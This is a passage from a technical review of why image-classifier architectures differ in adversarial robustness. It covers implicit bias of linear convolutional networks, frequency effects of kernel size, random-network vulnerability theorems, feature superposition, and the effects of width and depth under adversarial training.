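Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, derived the bias for two kinds of linear network. The convolutional kind has L layers, of which the first L−1 are convolutions with kernels as wide as the whole input and the last is fully connected. In the other kind, all L layers are fully connected. Gradient descent tends towards solutions of these two problems:

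$$\text{fully connected: } \min_\beta \|\beta\|_2 \qquad\qquad \text{convolutional: } \min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}$$

In both cases, every training image must have a margin of at least 1, meaning that its score favours the correct class by at least that much. The penalty is defined by

$$\|\hat\beta\|_p = \Big(\sum_d |\hat\beta[d]|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

At depth 2, p is 1 and the penalty is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which favours solutions with many weights at exactly zero. Adding layers lowers p and strengthens this preference. Fully connected networks have the ℓ2 penalty at every depth, which spreads the weight over all the useful components.

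The result covers almost all two-class datasets that a linear classifier can separate. It applies to an exponential loss, a single output and one-dimensional convolutions that wrap around the edges, though Gunasekar and colleagues say it extends directly to two dimensions. They also assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) weakened these convergence assumptions. Beyond depth 2, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the penalty, which need not have the smallest penalty.

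The penalty arises in three steps:

1. The exponential loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the outcome depends on their proportions. Gradient descent tends towards proportions that achieve the required margin with the smallest sum of squared weights over all layers.
2. A convolution multiplies each Fourier component by its own number and never turns one component into another. The network's overall weight for a component is therefore a product of L numbers, one from each layer.
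3. The cheapest way to make a product of size b from L numbers is to give each of them the size b^(1/L). Their squares then add up to L·b^(2/L), and summing over all components gives a cost that ranks solutions in the same order as the ℓ(2/L) penalty.

In a three-layer network, for example, a component with weight 1 adds 3 to the penalty, while one with weight 0.125 adds 0.75. Reducing the weight to an eighth reduces the penalty only to a quarter, so the penalty is lower when the weight is concentrated on a few components. A fully connected network doesn't have this bias because its first layer can combine all the components, and the remaining layers only have to rescale the result.

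### An example with two frequencies

Suppose two components predict the class. Their coefficients are 1 and 0.8 in every image of one class, and −1 and −0.8 in every image of the other. A classifier with weights a and b reaches the required margin if a + 0.8b ≥ 1. The table compares three solutions. The ℓ2 distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, and the costs are the sums of squared weights from step 3.

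| Components used | Weights | ℓ2 distance | Cost, convolutional, depth 2 | Cost, convolutional, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.61, 0.49 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 4.02 |
| Stronger only | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Weaker only | 0, 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 3.48 |

A fully connected network learns the first solution, which has the smallest ℓ2 norm, while a convolutional network of depth 2 learns the second. Both classify every clean image correctly, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 can fool the convolutional network on every image and the fully connected one on none. Depth has this effect only with convolution, since a fully connected network keeps its distance of 1.28 at any depth.

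At depth 3, using only the stronger component still gives the lowest penalty. However, the theorem also allows training to end with only the weaker one, because shifting a little weight to the stronger component would raise the penalty. In that case, the distance would be 0.80.

The example shows that a network can be easier to attack because it has learned fewer features. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.9, the weaker component is a useful, non-robust feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, since an attacker can change its value from 0.8 to −0.1. Yet the network that uses this component is more robust than the one that doesn't, because an ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between both components to fool it.

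### A different attack reverses the ranking

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) connected these penalties to robustness. For a linear classifier with a margin of 1, the distance to the boundary is 1 divided by a norm of the weights, and the type of attack determines which norm. Minimizing that norm during training therefore maximizes robustness to that attack.

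The attack that matches a two-layer convolutional network limits the change to each Fourier component separately, which Faghri and colleagues call a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget. In the example, the distance under this budget is 1 for the convolutional network and 1/(0.61 + 0.49) = 0.91 for the fully connected one, so the ranking reverses. As with features A and B earlier, the attacker can shift both components at once, so relying on the weaker one reduces robustness overall.

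The optimizer also affects which attacks a model resists best. For a plain linear model, gradient descent maximizes robustness to ℓ2 attacks, coordinate descent (which changes one weight at a time) to ℓ∞ attacks, and sign gradient descent (which uses only the signs of the gradients) to ℓ1 attacks. These guarantees are for robustness on the training images. When Faghri and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data, the convolutional network approached the predicted maximum slowly and stopped slightly short of it, possibly because they did not train it for long enough.

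### Small kernels

Practical convolutional networks use kernels much smaller than the image. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) shows how the penalty for two-layer linear networks depends on kernel size. A one-pixel kernel multiplies every Fourier component by the same number, and the penalty is the ℓ2 norm, as in a fully connected network. A kernel as wide as the image gives the ℓ1 penalty on the Fourier coefficients. For single-channel images, widening the network by adding filters does not change the penalty at any kernel size.

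For a kernel of two pixels, the penalty is

$$R(\beta) = 2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\;\sum_{d}\frac{|\hat\beta[d]|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi d/D)}}$$

The cosine is 1 at the lowest frequency and −1 at the highest, so a positive α favours low frequencies and a negative α favours high ones. The kernel can add neighbouring pixels, which keeps broad patterns, or subtract them, which keeps fine ones. The better choice depends on the training data, so this formula does not imply a general preference for high frequencies.

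Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, argue that small kernels favour high frequencies. They rely on the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a filter that covers few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. This explains why a small kernel spreads its response over more frequencies, but not why the response should shift towards higher ones. That shift would occur if a larger kernel responded mainly to low frequencies, as it might on natural images.

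The general proof in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the work, also has a gap. It assumes that when two filters combine, the share of energy (the sum of squared coefficients) at low frequencies is at most the product of their separate shares. Two one-pixel filters are a counterexample. Each has half its energy in the lower half of the frequencies, and so does their combination, but the assumption implies at most a quarter.

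The experiments support the claim better. Caro and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3×3 up to the full 32×32. Smaller kernels put a larger share of the learned weights' energy at high frequencies, and the difference was greater with three hidden layers than with one. They also tested locally connected networks, which use equally small patches but learn separate weights for each position. These had less energy at high frequencies, so the effect depends on using the same filter at every position as well as on small patches. The pattern was different on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain little useful high-frequency information.

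### Hiding a signal in the images

In the 2020 version of the work, Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested directly which features each network learns. They added a faint pattern for each class, confined to low, medium or high frequencies, to both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10. A linear network classifies about 41% of the images correctly without any added pattern, so higher accuracy shows that it has learned the pattern.

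| Linear network | Hidden layers | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, full-width kernels | 1 | 100.0% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Convolutional, full-width kernels | 3 | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 1 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 3 | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 100.0% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
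| Locally connected | 3 | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The columns cannot be compared with each other because the high-frequency pattern's scaling factor was a thousandth of the low-frequency pattern's. Within the last column, adding two hidden layers to the network with small kernels raised accuracy from 53.6% to 98.5%. Depth made no such difference with full-width kernels. The small-kernel result is direct evidence that depth can help a convolutional network learn a faint but useful pattern, which an attacker could presumably erase or reverse with a small perturbation.

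A preference for few frequencies probably does not explain this result. When the researchers scattered a pattern over a tenth of all frequencies, small kernels again did best, with 92.3% accuracy compared with 79.6% for full-width kernels and 45.3% for a fully connected network. But on ordinary CIFAR-10, the weights learned with small kernels were less concentrated on a few frequencies than those of the full-width network. Small shared kernels must help in some other way, perhaps by affecting the speed of training.

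These differences in learned features did not produce a measurable difference in vulnerability. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture that Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked. These included vision transformers, whose perturbations had more low-frequency energy than those of a ResNet-18 with similar accuracy. The kernel affected what a successful perturbation looked like, but the attack was too strong to show whether any of these networks was harder to fool, which a smaller budget might reveal.

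### Directions that an architecture learns easily

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, studied the same question in standard nonlinear networks. They built datasets of 32×32 images in which only one pattern v predicts the label y, which is +1 or −1:

$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w$$

Here w is random noise that does not overlap with v. They made one dataset for each Fourier component, all with the same signal strength (ε = 1) and noise level, and trained LeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet on 10,000 images from each.

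A simple linear classifier can solve this task. The larger networks fitted nearly all their training images but did well on new images only when v had certain frequencies, and DenseNet did so for only a few. At other frequencies, they had memorized the noise. Removing the pooling layers made accuracy much more even across frequencies, so pooling is a major source of the bias.

In all of these datasets, canceling the signal takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1, whatever the frequency of v. The features are therefore equally robust to ℓ2 attacks, but the networks learn some of them much more easily than others, so a feature's robustness doesn't determine how easily an architecture learns it.

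Fourier components are only one way to divide up an image, so the researchers also looked for the directions that each architecture itself favours. They call these neural anisotropy directions and estimate them without any training:

1. Give the network random weights.
2. Compute the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels.
3. Repeat with many sets of random weights, and average the products of the gradient with itself, 𝔼[∇f ∇fᵀ].
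4. Take the eigenvectors of this matrix, in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

The first directions are the ones an untrained network is most sensitive to on average. When the researchers used each direction as the pattern v, test accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last. The directions are not simply ordered from low to high frequency, and those of a ResNet-18 combine many separate frequencies.

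Two experiments extended the result to CIFAR-10. In the first, the researchers replaced each training image's content along one of a ResNet-18's directions with a small signal that identified the class. When the signal lay along one of the first directions, the network learned little else and did badly on ordinary test images, but when it lay along one of the last, the network made little use of it and performed almost normally. In the second experiment, they reversed the order of the directions in all the images, swapping the content of the first with that of the last, and so on. This lost no information, and the networks still fitted the training images, but their test accuracy fell sharply.

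This is strong evidence that architecture influences which useful features a network learns. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy or determine how each part of the architecture shapes the directions, so their results do not show whether depth matters.

### From linear networks to natural images

The exact effect of depth probably does not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Gunasekar and colleagues expect a related penalty, but not the same one, in networks with parallel filters, max pooling and nonlinear activations. Caro and colleagues found a similar pattern in small nonlinear networks. Depth changed the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier weights in networks with full-width kernels, but it did not change the ℓ2 norm in fully connected networks.

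Training time also differs, because the theorem describes the limit of endless training. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that, in a simpler kind of linear network, the bias also depends on how closely the network has fitted its training data. If training stops early, the network may not yet show the preference for few features, particularly if its initial weights were large.

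Faghri and colleagues found that one of their predictions failed on CIFAR-10. In linear models, the weakest penalty on the weights gave the greatest robustness, but weakening the corresponding penalty in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, made a deep network less robust. The broader idea that architecture influences robustness through training has more support. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank et al., 2024) reports that implicit bias from the architecture or the optimizer can also affect robustness when networks train on perturbed images.

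A feature's robustness depends on how strong it is compared with the attack budget, so even if small kernels and depth do favour high frequencies in natural images, they do not necessarily favour non-robust features. If photographs of one class were brighter on the left by 1/255, this difference would be a low-frequency feature that an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 could easily reverse. A pattern of thin black and white stripes is high-frequency but much harder to erase.

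Standard CIFAR-10 networks are often easier to fool with high-frequency changes than with low-frequency ones. Faghri and colleagues fooled one such network with high-frequency changes at a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but needed 50/255 when they allowed only low frequencies. However, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that removing high-frequency information from the input does not make a network robust, because low-frequency attacks still work.

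The dataset also affects which frequencies networks are vulnerable to. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images from ImageNet, and concluded that adversarial examples have no fixed frequency range. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 networks were sensitive to both high and low frequencies, while networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, were much more vulnerable to low ones. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that adversarial training can increase vulnerability to low-frequency perturbations while reducing vulnerability to high-frequency ones.

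## Vulnerability without learned features: random networks and crowded representations

A network with random weights has learned no features from data, robust or non-robust, but it can still be easy to fool. Its predictions are meaningless, so an adversarial example here is just an input whose predicted class changes under a small perturbation.

Since 2020, several proofs have shown that most random networks of several kinds have adversarial examples close to any given input. If some of this sensitivity survives training, it could lower a classifier's robust accuracy even if the classifier has learned no non-robust features.

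### One random layer

Take a network with one layer and one output, f(x) = w·x, which chooses between two classes by the sign of f. Draw each of its d weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The vector w then has a length close to 1, and it is also the gradient of f with respect to the pixels. The score f(x) is a sum of d terms with random signs that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only ‖x‖/√d. The shortest perturbation that changes the sign runs along the gradient, and its length is

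$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. If the values lie between 0 and 1 and their root mean square is 0.5, the image has a length of 27.7 and the score has a typical size of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, less than 2% of the image's length, can then change the class for about 68% of random weight vectors, and one of length 1 can change it for about 95%. Ilyas and colleagues used the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to build their relabelled images.

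The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction. Random noise of length 0.5 typically shifts the score by only 0.009, because very little of the noise points along w.

### Deeper random networks

In a multilayer network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so it could shrink before the attack moves the score far enough. The proofs therefore have to show that the gradient stays large along the attacker's path.

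*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) shows that fully connected ReLU networks with random weights are usually vulnerable to small perturbations when each layer is much narrower than the one before. A ReLU switches off some of a layer's neurons, which removes the matching columns from the next weight matrix. If that matrix has far more columns than rows, the remaining columns still span the output space, so the gradient cannot vanish. Gradient descent with small enough steps then changes the class within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, times a factor logarithmic in d, where d is the input dimension.

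Many real networks don't narrow in this way. The first layer of VGG-16, for example, turns 150,528 pixel values into about 3.2 million activations. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) relaxed the narrowing condition, requiring only that the narrowest layer's width exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's. They proved that the gradient hardly changes near the input, so the network behaves almost like a single linear layer and one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. This is close to the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014.

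*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed many activation functions besides ReLU. This result rules out the possibility, left open by the earlier width limits, that extremely wide random networks are more robust.

These theorems describe networks as they grow without limit, and they guarantee little about networks of ordinary size. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. For one hidden layer and a CIFAR-10 image, this minimum has more than 200 digits even if C is 1. The distance of 0.5 calculated above is exact for one layer but only a guide for deeper networks.

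All three results also assume a fixed depth. Bartlett and colleagues showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because each random ReLU layer brings different inputs closer together. If two inputs enter a very wide layer at an angle θ, they leave it at a smaller angle θ′, where

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta$$

Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. After enough layers, the network gives nearly the same output for every input of the same length, so it has no adversarial examples. This robustness is trivial, because the network puts every image in one class. Bartlett and colleagues proved that adversarial examples disappear in networks with at least d³ layers, which is about 29 billion for CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't directly apply to a ResNet-152.

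Montanari and Wu point out that a random network must have adversarial examples at any depth if it assigns a substantial share of inputs to each class. This follows from isoperimetry, which implies that almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region covering a substantial share of it. However, they expect a single gradient step to find these examples less easily in a deeper network, because the function becomes rougher. Depth could therefore make a random network look more robust under a one-step attack without making it more robust, much as batch normalization did in trained networks.

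### Random convolutional networks

A convolutional layer reuses the same few weights at every position, so its weight matrix is much less random than that of a fully connected layer and harder to analyze. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoided this difficulty by considering rotations of the channels. An input with c channels has a vector of c numbers at each position, and rotating all these vectors in the same way gives a new input. A random first layer is equally likely to produce any given output from the original input or the rotated one, so the original behaves like a random point among all its rotations. If the network assigns a sizable share of the rotations to each class, isoperimetry implies that most of them lie close to the decision boundary.

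The proof shows that adversarial examples exist but not how to find them. It also relies on a large number of channels, and a colour image has only three, which leaves little room for rotation. Even with four channels, Daniely's bound for odd activation functions (those with σ(−x) = −σ(x)) gives no guarantee for perturbations with a norm less than 1.5 times that of the image.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) lowered the bound on the distance to an adversarial example to the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the input x. One gradient step of this length changes the class with at least 95% probability, provided that most input values are not close to zero.

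Convolution acts on each Fourier component separately, so one can bound how much a random layer amplifies each frequency and then combine the bounds. Because no frequency grows by more than a constant factor, the gradient changes little over the length of the step.

This result requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of channels must not rise much from one layer to the next. At every stage, including the input, it must also exceed a large constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Even if that constant were 1, a 32×32 image would need seven channels. Going from 3 colour channels to 64 filters, as VGG does, is also too large a rise.

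The table compares the assumptions. A fixed depth is one that does not grow with the size of the input.

| Result | Random network | Depth | Width | Perturbation as a share of the input's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | 1/√d, times logarithmic factors |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | A constant times 1/√d |
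| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, many activations | Fixed | Growing with d, no upper limit | Slightly above 1/√d |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Fixed | Channels growing faster than the logarithm of the input size | About 1/√c, less for typical inputs |
| Daniely | Convolutional first layer, odd activations | Any | Any | About 1/√c, less for typical inputs |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations | Fixed | Channels rising little between layers | A constant times 1/√d |

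Four of the six rows give nearly the same distance for very different networks. The theorems therefore help explain why random networks in general are vulnerable, but they can't be used to rank architectures. Any difference between a random VGG and a random ResNet would lie in constants that the proofs only bound loosely, and none of the proofs covers batch normalization or skip connections.

### The size of the image

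The one-layer argument also implies that vulnerability should increase with image size. With random weights, the fast gradient sign method shifts the score by about 0.8·ε·√d. The table gives the perturbations needed to overcome a typical score of 0.5.

| Image | Number of values | Length of the image | ℓ2 perturbation | ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 2.9/255 |
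| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 194 | 0.5 | 0.4/255 |

Fooling a random network on a larger image takes an ℓ2 perturbation of the same size, but a much smaller change to each pixel value. If trained networks kept this property, ImageNet classifiers would be easier to fool than CIFAR-10 classifiers at a given ℓ∞ budget, whatever features they had learned.

But the prediction depends on the weights being random. Suppose a researcher quadruples the number of pixels in an image by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels. A trained classifier could produce the same scores as before by giving each new pixel a quarter of the old weight. It would be no easier to fool, because an ℓ∞ attacker would need the same change per pixel and an ℓ2 attacker would need a perturbation twice as long.

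Training, regularization and normalization can all change how image size affects vulnerability. Weight decay and batch normalization had large effects on robustness in the experiments of Galloway and colleagues, so image size alone can't predict how vulnerable a trained network is. Still, larger inputs lowered robustness in all three supernets that Tang and colleagues tested, which suggests that ordinary training does not completely remove the effect of size. However, larger photographs also contain finer detail, some of which could supply extra non-robust features.

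### How much sensitivity survives training

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits. The networks had two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the images were scaled so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 images tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. This is the order of magnitude that the theory predicts for random networks, but it does not show that the cause is the same, since non-robust features could produce a similar distance.

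Montanari and Wu cite a proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are also vulnerable if they were trained on at most about √d images, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the proof doesn't cover networks trained on the full set of 50,000 images.

However, when Siddiqui and Breuel reset early layers of a trained ResNet-50 to random weights, the network tended to become more robust on CIFAR-10. That should not have happened if random weights were the main source of its vulnerability.

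Another way to check whether vulnerability comes from the random initial weights is to see if attacks transfer between networks. Two random weight vectors in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a perturbation that shifts one classifier's score by 0.5 typically shifts the other's by only 0.009 and almost never transfers. Sensitivity left over from the initial weights should therefore differ between copies of a network trained from different seeds. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on a standard ResNet-50, most successful attacks at 1/255 had little effect on the other copies, while nearly all of those at 8/255 affected them too. Leftover sensitivity could matter substantially at very small budgets, although other chance differences in training could also keep attacks from transferring. At 8/255 it can rarely be the whole explanation, but it could still contribute to attacks that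 mainly exploit patterns all the copies share.

This check is less reliable for convolutional networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that untrained networks with the same architecture are, on average, more sensitive to some directions than to others. Copies with different seeds could therefore share a weakness that comes from their design rather than the data. Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations show that individual networks have weaknesses that others don't share, but they don't show whether a shared weakness was learned.

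In the experiment with relabelled images, networks trained on the permuted set learned something useful about ordinary images, so leftover sensitivity can't be the only thing attacks exploit in a standard ResNet-50.

To test whether initial sensitivity contributes to differences between architectures, researchers could rank untrained VGGs and ResNets by |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ and compare this with their ranking by robust accuracy after training. The rankings may not agree, since training removed most of the initial difference between VGG and ResNet in style transfer.

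### Features that share dimensions

Superposition, a way that trained networks can store features, is another possible source of vulnerability. Here, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents something in the input, such as fur or a wheel. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most images, so the layer can store many more than n features if their directions overlap.

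Overlapping features interfere. Let h be the layer's activations, f_i the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1) and a_i the strength of that feature in the image. A later layer that reads feature j obtains

$$h \cdot f_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

This sum, the interference, is usually small because only a few features are present at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how a network can suppress it with negative biases, which remove weak activations. This protection fails if an attacker slightly changes many overlapping features, each in the direction that increases the interference. The paper argues that the vulnerability compounds across layers. If so, greater depth could make it worse.

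For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features at 120° to one another, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading of the first feature is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃. Suppose an attacker can change each strength by up to 0.2. If the network stored the features separately, the reading would change by at most 0.2. With superposition, the attacker can lower a₁ and raise the other two, which changes the reading by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. All three features may be useful and individually robust, so the extra vulnerability comes from the way the network stores them.

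*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this in small artificial models by making the features sparser, which led the models to store more of them. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. A simple calculation suggests why. If k features are spread evenly over n dimensions, the squared length of a reading's gradient with respect to the feature strengths is k/n. In the example this is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, or three features divided by two dimensions. The paper makes no firm claim about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

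*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to vision transformers. Feature sparsity and correlation affected how the models arranged the features. This arrangement and the resulting interference helped predict which attacks transferred and which classes were most susceptible. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that vulnerability requires it.

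Interference between features offers a different explanation for transfer. If the data largely determine how a network arranges its features, two networks trained on the same images may have similar interference, and perturbations could transfer between them even if each feature is robust. Architectures that compress the same features into different numbers of dimensions might arrange them differently and share fewer weaknesses.

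Superposition would also complicate the experiment with relabelled images. An attack targeting "cat" would partly strengthen real cat features and partly change unrelated features that overlap with them. In the evenly spread model, the cat feature accounts for only n/k of the perturbation's squared length, or a quarter when there are four features per dimension. A new network could learn something about cats from that quarter, so its success would not prove that the original attack relied only on non-robust features.

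### What each account predicts about width

Under the superposition hypothesis, a wider network should be more robust if it stores the same number of features. With 1,024 features, widening a layer from 256 to 512 neurons cuts the features per dimension from four to two. But a wider network may also store more features. If it stores 2,048, the ratio stays at four and the interference need not fall.

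Measurements on standard networks provide little evidence either way. Benz and colleagues found that LIGS rises slightly with width, which is consistent with a small reduction in interference, but LIGS does not measure the number of features. Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because it discourages non-robust features and, according to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, also prunes features that interfere.

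Neither account yet quantifies how much of the difference between two architectures it explains. The random-network theorems give the same order of distance for most of the designs they cover, and the 2025 paper on interference leaves measuring the "adversarial cost" of superposition to future work.

A better test would be to train one architecture at several widths on the same images, with similar clean accuracy, and estimate the number of features per dimension in each network. If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, robust accuracy should rise as that number falls. If the main cause is sensitivity left over from random weights, width should make little difference. If the networks differ mainly in the non-robust features they use, a new network trained on perturbations from the less robust networks should classify ordinary images more accurately than one trained on perturbations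 from the more robust networks.

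## Depth, width and design under adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features, so comparing adversarially trained architectures shows how well each one classifies images without them. This comparison does not measure how many non-robust features each would learn under standard training.

### Capacity and width

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks. Making a CIFAR-10 ResNet ten times wider raised both its clean and its robust accuracy. They argued that a boundary has to be more complicated to leave a margin around every image than to only separate the images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* reported a similar need for depth on ImageNet, where the robustness of ResNets was still increasing with depth at 638 layers.

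Most later studies start from the widened design, known as a Wide ResNet. WRN-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of filters. It has three stages of five residual blocks each. On CIFAR-10, the stages' feature maps measure 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8, in that order.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) questioned whether width itself helps. Robust accuracy requires predictions to be both correct and stable, so they measured stability separately. A network's perturbation stability is the share of images for which no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

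One study trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES variant of adversarial training. Wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability. As a result, a network with a widening factor of 5 was slightly more robust than one with a factor of 10.

The cause may be a training setting rather than the width. Wu and colleagues write the loss for an image x as

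$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big]$$

where λ controls how heavily training penalizes a rise in loss under attack. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Researchers often tuned λ on a small network and then reused it for a wide one. Wu and colleagues argue that the loss of a wider network can change faster around each image, so it needs a larger λ, and they report that increasing λ made wide networks more robust. A comparison of widths at one fixed λ can therefore make wide networks look worse than they are.

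### Shrinking the last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, asked where in a network extra capacity helps. They gave each of the three stages of a WRN-34-10 one, three, five, seven or nine blocks, which produced 125 networks. They trained all of them adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD.

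The number of parameters was a poor predictor of robustness. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and robust accuracy varied by about six points among networks with around 20 million. The five most robust networks had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many parameters as the standard WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

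Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as removing blocks from it, but removing the whole stage lowered robust accuracy by two points. Huang, Wang and colleagues chose widening factors of 10, 10 and 4, then scaled all three up or down together.

| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
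| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Adding capacity still helps under adversarial training, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1 million to 17 million parameters raised accuracy under attack by four points, and quadrupling the size from there added less than half a point.

Their explanation relies on the network's sensitivity, as measured by its Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with n layers and random Gaussian weights, they derive the bound

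$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers make each factor larger, and more layers add more factors. A larger network can therefore fit the perturbed training images better but may also be more sensitive.

The bound treats all layers alike, so it does not explain why the last stage is special. When Huang, Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity in trained networks, narrowing the first stage reduced that stage's sensitivity but not the whole network's. They suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output. The bound grows with width only if σ stays the same. Common initialization methods scale σ in proportion to 1/√h, so each factor is the same at any width.

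Under AutoAttack, the largest redesigned network in the table beat a WRN-34-12 by 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the training method. It has almost the same number of parameters as the WRN-34-12 but needs about twice as many arithmetic operations per image, according to figures in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022). A 3×3 filter has nine weights per input channel in any stage, but a network applies it at 1,024 positions in the first stage and only 64 in the last, so moving parameters to earlier stages adds computation. The extra computation could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because shrinking the later part of a VGG-11 raised its accuracy slightly, from 39.8% to 40.7%, while removing over a third of its parameters.

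### Deep, narrow networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks. They too found that robust accuracy correlated little with total depth or total width, and that the best networks had small last stages. They then compared depth with width at a fixed amount of computation, so a network could gain blocks only by becoming narrower.

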